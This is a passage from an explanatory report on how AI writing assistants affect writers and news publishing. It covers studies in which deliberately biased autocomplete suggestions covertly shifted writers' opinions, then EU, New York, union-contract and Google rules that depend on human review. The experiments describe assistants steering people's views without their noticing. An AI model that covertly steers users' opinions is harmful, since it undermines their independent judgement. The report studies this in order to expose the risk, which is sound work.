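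*Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) reports that people with a biased assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph that agreed with it. They were also significantly more likely to express the same opinion in a survey. The survey came straight after the writing, so it doesn't show how long the change lasted.

In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied how this happens by interviewing 19 people who had just written on the same topic with a biased assistant, and showing them a replay of their own session. The assistant offered text whenever the writer paused for about two seconds. Many writers were still thinking at that point, so they evaluated the assistant's text instead of coming up with their own next point, and then elaborated on the suggestion.

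The researchers also analysed 1,291 recorded sessions. Topics the assistant had suggested were much more likely to appear in the finished essay, even after the researchers allowed for text the writer had accepted directly. For example, a writer may reject a suggested sentence about loneliness among teenagers and then write a paragraph about loneliness in their own words. The writers felt in full control because they could always edit the text. Both a record of accepted suggestions and an AI-text detector would understate the assistant's influence.

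A larger follow-up by Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues appeared in *Science Advances* in March 2026. It had more than 2,500 participants and covered the death penalty, voting rights for felons and standardised tests in schools, among other issues. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* that, on average, writers' attitudes moved towards the assistant's position by nearly half a point on a five-point scale. This was also true of the roughly 30% who accepted no suggestions.

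Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that the suggestions changed people's views more than a set of ready-made arguments did. The researchers suggest that people persuade themselves when they write an opinion down. This does not fully account for people who accepted none of the suggestions, unless they took up the assistant's topics in their own words, as participants did in Bhat and colleagues' sessions.

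Most participants did not notice the bias, and The Transmitter reports that most called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced". Warning participants before or after they wrote did not help. "Their attitudes about the issues still shifted," Naaman told Scientific American.

Warnings may work better in a conversation than in an autocomplete tool. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT tried to talk people out of misconceptions about economics and was less persuasive to those who saw it as politically biased. People in an argument know that the other side wants to convince them, whereas someone who accepts half a sentence from an autocomplete tool may experience it as their own thought and so not resist it.

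A model's suggestions can influence what people write even when they aren't meant to promote a view. In *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, Welzel and Vincent (2026) had 47 people write about a short story, with or without a model's suggestion to look at. Those who saw a complete answer wrote text that was closer to it in wording and sentiment. The researchers had checked the suggestions for accuracy, so this was not a failure to catch errors, and some of the writers may have agreed with the suggestions.

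The shift in the writer's own view matters most for human review. A reporter checks a draft's fairness against their own sense of what is fair, which the assistant had also shifted in these experiments. An editor who has never seen the suggestions would be a better judge, but none of the experiments tested whether such an editor would notice the slant.

The assistants in the two main experiments were also deliberately one-sided, so an ordinary writing tool probably has a smaller effect. Bhat and colleagues argue that the same process operates with subtler biases, because any assistant has to select which examples and arguments to offer. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* raises the possibility that one biased model with many users could sway a whole population. With millions of users, even a shift too small to notice in one writer could matter.

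### Can paid participants stand in for editors?

Most of these experiments recruited people through online advertisements for paid work. Irons and colleagues' participants earned $12 an hour and spent 17 minutes on the task. They were not publishing under their own names and had no particular knowledge of capercaillies. Some online workers also secretly use chatbots to check their answers, in which case the results partly reflect the chatbot's ability instead of the participant's. Welzel and Vincent excluded 7 of their 54 recruits for using outside tools, and cite an estimate that 33% to 46% of online workers use language models for text tasks.

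Other features of the experiments make checking easier than it is at work. The participants knew their only task was to judge the answers, had the relevant source one click away and found an error in nearly every third answer. An editor may have many other tasks and a draft with no sources attached. Professional skill should help editors, and the changes that people with doctorates made to AI abstracts suggest that it does. But most of the physicians missed errors in the kind of message they answer every day.

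The comparisons between methods are therefore more likely than the percentages to hold in a newsroom. There is no obvious reason why editors would gain more from a model's defence of its draft than from the passage the draft came from. The 74% and 81% could be far too high for a tired editor, or too low for a specialist in the subject.

A newspaper could measure how many errors its own staff catch. If somebody at Bergens Tidende planted one error in every tenth AI summary for a month, that would make about 50 planted errors. With a catch rate near 70%, the paper could estimate the true rate to within about 13 percentage points. The staff would have to know that a test was running, which might make them more careful than usual, and someone would have to remove the errors they missed before the summaries went online.

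## Laws, contracts and search rules that turn on human review

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act has required publishers to tell readers when AI generated or altered a text meant to inform the public on matters of public interest. Publishers don't have to do this if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes responsibility for publishing it.

### The conditions in Article 50(4)

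The duty falls on the "deployer", the person or organisation that uses the AI system under its own authority. When a newspaper's staff use a model at work, the newspaper is the deployer, not the journalist. A platform that only hosts other people's posts isn't a deployer. A publisher outside the EU is a deployer if it expects people in the EU to read the text. This is how the European Commission interprets the law in its July guidelines, which aren't binding because only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means.

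The rule may not cover material that a publisher buys from others. According to the guidelines, a company that commissions an advertisement without deciding whether or how the agency uses AI isn't a deployer. By the same reasoning, a European newspaper that bought a summer guide the way the *Chicago Sun-Times* did might not be the deployer of the freelancer's chatbot. The duty to label would then fall on the freelancer, and the one in the *Sun-Times* case had told nobody that he used AI.

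The text must be published, which means a fairly large number of unrelated people can read it. A newspaper behind a paywall qualifies, but a company's internal network doesn't. Its purpose must also be to inform, by communicating knowledge, opinions or facts. The Commission reads "matters of public interest" broadly, to include politics, the courts, public health, consumer safety and any economic, scientific or cultural development that people might debate. That covers most journalism and a lifestyle site's article comparing diets for a particular disease, but not a fantasy novel.

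A publisher must meet two conditions to use the exemption. First, the text must have undergone either human review, which in the Commission's view must include fact-checking, or editorial control. Editorial control means that a responsible editor can approve, change or reject the text on grounds such as accuracy and the trustworthiness of its sources, and does so in practice. Second, a person or company must hold editorial responsibility, meaning the ultimate legal responsibility for publication. Readers should be able to find out easily who that is, but the publisher can give the name in the website's terms and conditions. An AI label that appears only there would not count, because few people would see it.

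The AI Omnibus, the set of amendments to the AI Act that lawmakers adopted this summer, did not postpone this rule. It gave the makers of existing AI systems until 2 December to add machine-readable marks to their output, a separate duty under Article 50(2). Publishers don't have to label text they put online before 2 August, but they do have to label text that a model wrote before that date if they publish it later.

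### Four test cases

| Text | Does the rule cover it? | Does it need a label? |
|---|---|---|
| AI summary of a news article about a town council decision, which the reporter compared with the article | Yes | No, if the newspaper takes editorial responsibility |
| The same summary, which an editor approved without reading | Yes | Yes |
| AI-written product description | Only if it makes claims about matters such as health, consumer safety or sustainability | Usually not |
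| Private blog post about vaccines, written with a chatbot | No, because personal, non-professional use is exempt | No |

The difference between the first two cases can be small. At Bergens Tidende, reporters' checks last from a few seconds to two minutes. Two minutes is enough to compare a short text with a story the reporter has just written, but a few seconds is hardly enough to read it. If the editor who looked at the text next also spent only a few seconds on it, an EU newspaper would have to label it.

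Publishing unread text isn't illegal in itself. A newspaper could stop reviewing its summaries tomorrow as long as it labelled them.

The Commission draws a sensible line for product descriptions. A description that says the pride flag is made of "durable materials" needs no label, but one that calls a child's nightdress "flame-resistant" may fall under the labelling rule. A business could then leave the label off if it confirmed the claim with the manufacturer and took responsibility for the text.

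The exemption for private use lets a hobby blogger, but not someone who runs a site as a business, publish a chatbot's mistakes about vaccines to thousands of readers without a label. The content farms on NewsGuard's list don't disclose their use of AI, so those that publish unreviewed news for European readers are probably breaking the law, though an authority has to find a site's owner before it can fine the site.

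### Careful review or a signature

The exemption is meant to reward careful review, but nobody outside the publisher can easily tell whether it took place. The guidelines don't require publishers to record who checked a text, when, or against what.

The EU's code of practice on marking and labelling AI content is voluntary, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). Signatories commit to having suitable policies for review before publication and to making sure that someone holds editorial responsibility, according to *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* in the media law newsletter IRIS Legal Observations. Media companies can rely on their existing procedures. Signatories may use the code to show that they comply with the law, provided the Commission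 and the member states' AI Board judge it adequate, according to the law firm Jones Day's *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice* (2026). Publishers that don't sign have to explain their own measures, and authorities may ask them for more information.

This makes a written policy the easiest thing to show an inspector, although the guidelines state that a policy alone isn't review. Rules at Politiken and Berlingske required a person to check AI text, but both published false text that nobody had checked properly.

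A small publisher may save money by skipping human review, even at the risk of a fine. Suppose a publisher with a yearly turnover of €2 million puts out 10,000 AI summaries a year, and a proper check takes three minutes. Checking them all would take 500 hours and cost €20,000 at €40 an hour. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but small and medium-sized companies face the lower of the two, which here is €60,000. A publisher that skips the checks and leaves the label off therefore saves money on average if its yearly risk of the maximum fine is below one in three.

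It could legally save the same €20,000 by adding the label, so a false sign-off only lets it leave the page unlabelled. Publishers do seem to value unlabelled pages. Hardly any of the flagged American newspaper articles that Russell and colleagues sampled disclosed the use of AI, though no law required them to.

The rule exempts summaries that somebody checked and requires a label on the rest, regardless of accuracy. A summary with the wrong vote count is exempt if the person who checked it missed the mistake. Errors can still give an authority reason to investigate. If a summary quotes words that aren't in the article, the authority can ask who compared the two, but it can't conclude that nobody did, because reviewers miss some errors.

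There is nevertheless a good case for the exemption. Without it, a publisher would have to put the same label on carefully checked text as on unread text, and would gain nothing by checking. If half of all articles carried a label, readers would soon stop noticing it. Knowing who is legally responsible for a false statement also helps a reader harmed by it more than knowing that the publisher used a chatbot. And if the law demanded detailed proof of every check, officials would have to inspect how newspapers edit their political coverage, which in some countries is more dangerous than a few summaries published unread.

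The exemption works less well for slant. A fact-checker would pass the rent-vote report that quotes only the tenant, and the newspaper could then publish it without a label. If readers knew a model had written it, they might at least wonder what was left out.

### New York's bill drops the review

New York's legislature passed a bill in June 2026 that would require labels on AI-written news but not human review. When legislators presented it in February, it would have required both, PYMNTS reported. Earlier versions also included privacy safeguards for sources and a duty to tell staff about new AI tools, according to the Ethics and Journalism Initiative's *New York’s FAIR News Act Would Legislate AI Guidelines for Journalists* (2026), but the passed bill keeps only the labeling requirement.

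The final text of the New York State Senate's *New York fundamental artificial intelligence requirements in (FAIR) news act* (2025) requires a notice at the top of the page for any news content available in the state that generative AI "substantially composed, authored, or otherwise created". "News media" includes weather, traffic, sports and entertainment, in any form from newspapers to podcasts.

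Content that is eligible for copyright registration needs no label. The bill contains no explanation for this, but US copyright depends on human authorship, so this is an exemption for human work. It covers different work from the European exemption. If an editor compares every claim in an AI draft with its source and finds nothing to change, the article probably needs a label, because checking adds no authorship. Rewriting the draft in livelier language may add enough authorship to avoid a label, even if the editor checks no facts.

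The exemption is also hard to apply. *A Misguided Mandate to Regulate AI in the Newsroom* (2026), an opinion article from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, points out that under federal guidance, whether a work has enough human authorship is decided case by case. Newsrooms would have to answer an unsettled legal question for each story, and the article predicts that editors will label everything or give up AI.

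The state's attorney general would enforce the law through subpoenas, court orders and fines of $1,000 for a first offence and $5,000 for each later one. If a court treated every article as a separate offence, a site with 50 unlabelled AI articles would owe $246,000. A local newspaper could not afford that, and an anonymous content farm abroad would probably never pay it.

Jon Schleuss, president of the journalists' union NewsGuild, supports the bill because newsrooms can change or ignore their own AI guidelines. Gabe Rottman of the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press objects that it would force journalists to print a message the government has chosen, and that officials could use court orders to censor critical reporting. A journalism professor at New York University told the Ethics and Journalism Initiative that the word "substantially" is too vague, since it's unclear whether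 using a model for research would count.

The free-speech objection may decide whether the bill becomes law. Governor Kathy Hochul has until 31 December to sign or veto it, and in early December it still appeared to be awaiting her decision. She has signed a law requiring labels on AI-generated performers in advertisements. But in November she vetoed a bill that would have made AI platforms warn users about inaccurate answers, partly because it might have been unconstitutional, according to Campbell (2026), in *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*. She also objected that it would have covered fiction and art as well as factual text. The news bill is narrower, and would take effect 60 days after she signs it.

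Senator Patricia Fahy introduced the bill in July 2025 and told colleagues that a website soon reported it had passed (The Post-Journal, 2026). She said the site listed no directors or sources and that AI had clearly written the story. A label might have warned readers, but a person who looked up the bill would have found the mistake.

### The union contract at Politico

Since 2024, the union contract for journalists at the American news organisation Politico has required that a person oversee any AI tools used in newsgathering and that the tools meet the company's ethical standards. The company must also give 60 days' notice and negotiate before it introduces AI tools that substantially affect the journalists' jobs.

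The union brought a case over two products. Live Summaries covered the 2024 Democratic convention and vice-presidential debate prominently on the homepage. An arbitrator, a private judge who settles contract disputes between employers and unions, found that Politico had posted the summaries without human editing and outside its normal publishing system. They contained factual errors and lacked context, and nobody corrected them. Capitol AI Report-Builder produced 500-word reports for paying subscribers, with citations to articles by Politico's own journalists. No editor reviewed these reports either, and the arbitrator found "glaring errors" and misinterpretations in them.

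These details come from NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025), a press release from the winning side. It quotes the arbitrator as writing that AI "as used in these instances" can't yet match the accuracy and reliability of human work. Both products were published unreviewed, so the ruling is evidence against publishing AI text without an editor, but it doesn't show how well the same tools would have done with one.

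The union filed its grievances in August 2024, and the ruling came on 26 November 2025. After months of negotiation, Politico agreed to shut down the report builder and not to revive the summaries, according to NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools*. The debate and the convention were long over by then, so the remedy came too late to help the people who had read the faulty summaries.

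Article 50(4) would have let Politico keep both products if it labeled them, but its union contract did not. The contract covers only one employer, and it protects readers only indirectly, since its main purpose is to protect the journalists' jobs and standards. Most publishers of AI text have no union, and a content farm may have no journalists.

### Google's rule on mass-produced pages

In March 2024, Google added "scaled content abuse" to its spam policies for web search, replacing an older rule about automatically generated text. The new rule covers sites that produce many pages mainly to manipulate search rankings and not to help users. It applies whether people, software or both wrote the pages, and whether or not anyone reviewed them.

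A company that pays people to write 10,000 near-identical pages about plumbers in different towns can therefore break the rule even if an editor reads every one, while a shop can publish 10,000 useful AI-written product descriptions unread without breaking it. Google can rank offending pages lower or remove them from its results. When its staff impose the penalty by hand, the site's owner gets a notice and can ask for a review after fixing the problem.

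The rule can catch problems that review of single articles misses, because a search engine can compare thousands of pages from the same site. An editor who reads one plumber page finds nothing wrong with it. Losing its ranking could also hurt a content farm that depends on search traffic more than an unpaid fine would.

But value to the reader isn't the same as accuracy. A clear and original explanation of compound interest can be wrong, and CNET's articles kept their rankings after their errors became public. Enforcement also seems uneven, since Brown Brothers Media's AI-filled titles did well in Google's news service while most AI-written articles don't appear in its search results.

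### Who can find out whether anyone checked

| Rule | Who must review | When | Who can check that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 50(4) | A knowledgeable person or responsible editor, unless the publisher adds a label | Before publication | National authorities, on their own initiative or after a complaint |
| New York bill, if signed | Nobody | – | Nobody; the attorney general can check only for the label |
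| Politico's contract | A person who oversees the AI | Before publication, judging by the ruling | Union members, then an arbitrator |
| Google's spam policies | Nobody | – | Nobody; Google judges the pages after publication |

Politico's journalists could tell more easily than any outside authority that the summaries had bypassed normal editing, because they knew how their newsroom works. Europe could get some of the same benefit, since the AI Act lets anyone complain to an authority, including a publisher's own staff. An employee told to approve 200 summaries an hour, for example, knows that nobody is fact-checking them.

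An authority that receives such a complaint could ask for the publishing system's edit history, which in many systems already records when a draft arrived, who approved it and what changed. Two hundred approvals at intervals of 18 seconds would be strong evidence that nobody compared the summaries with the articles. Longer intervals would prove less, because an editor can leave a draft open for three minutes without reading it. To learn whether reviewers catch errors, the authority would need a test with planted errors, which neither the law nor the guidelines require.
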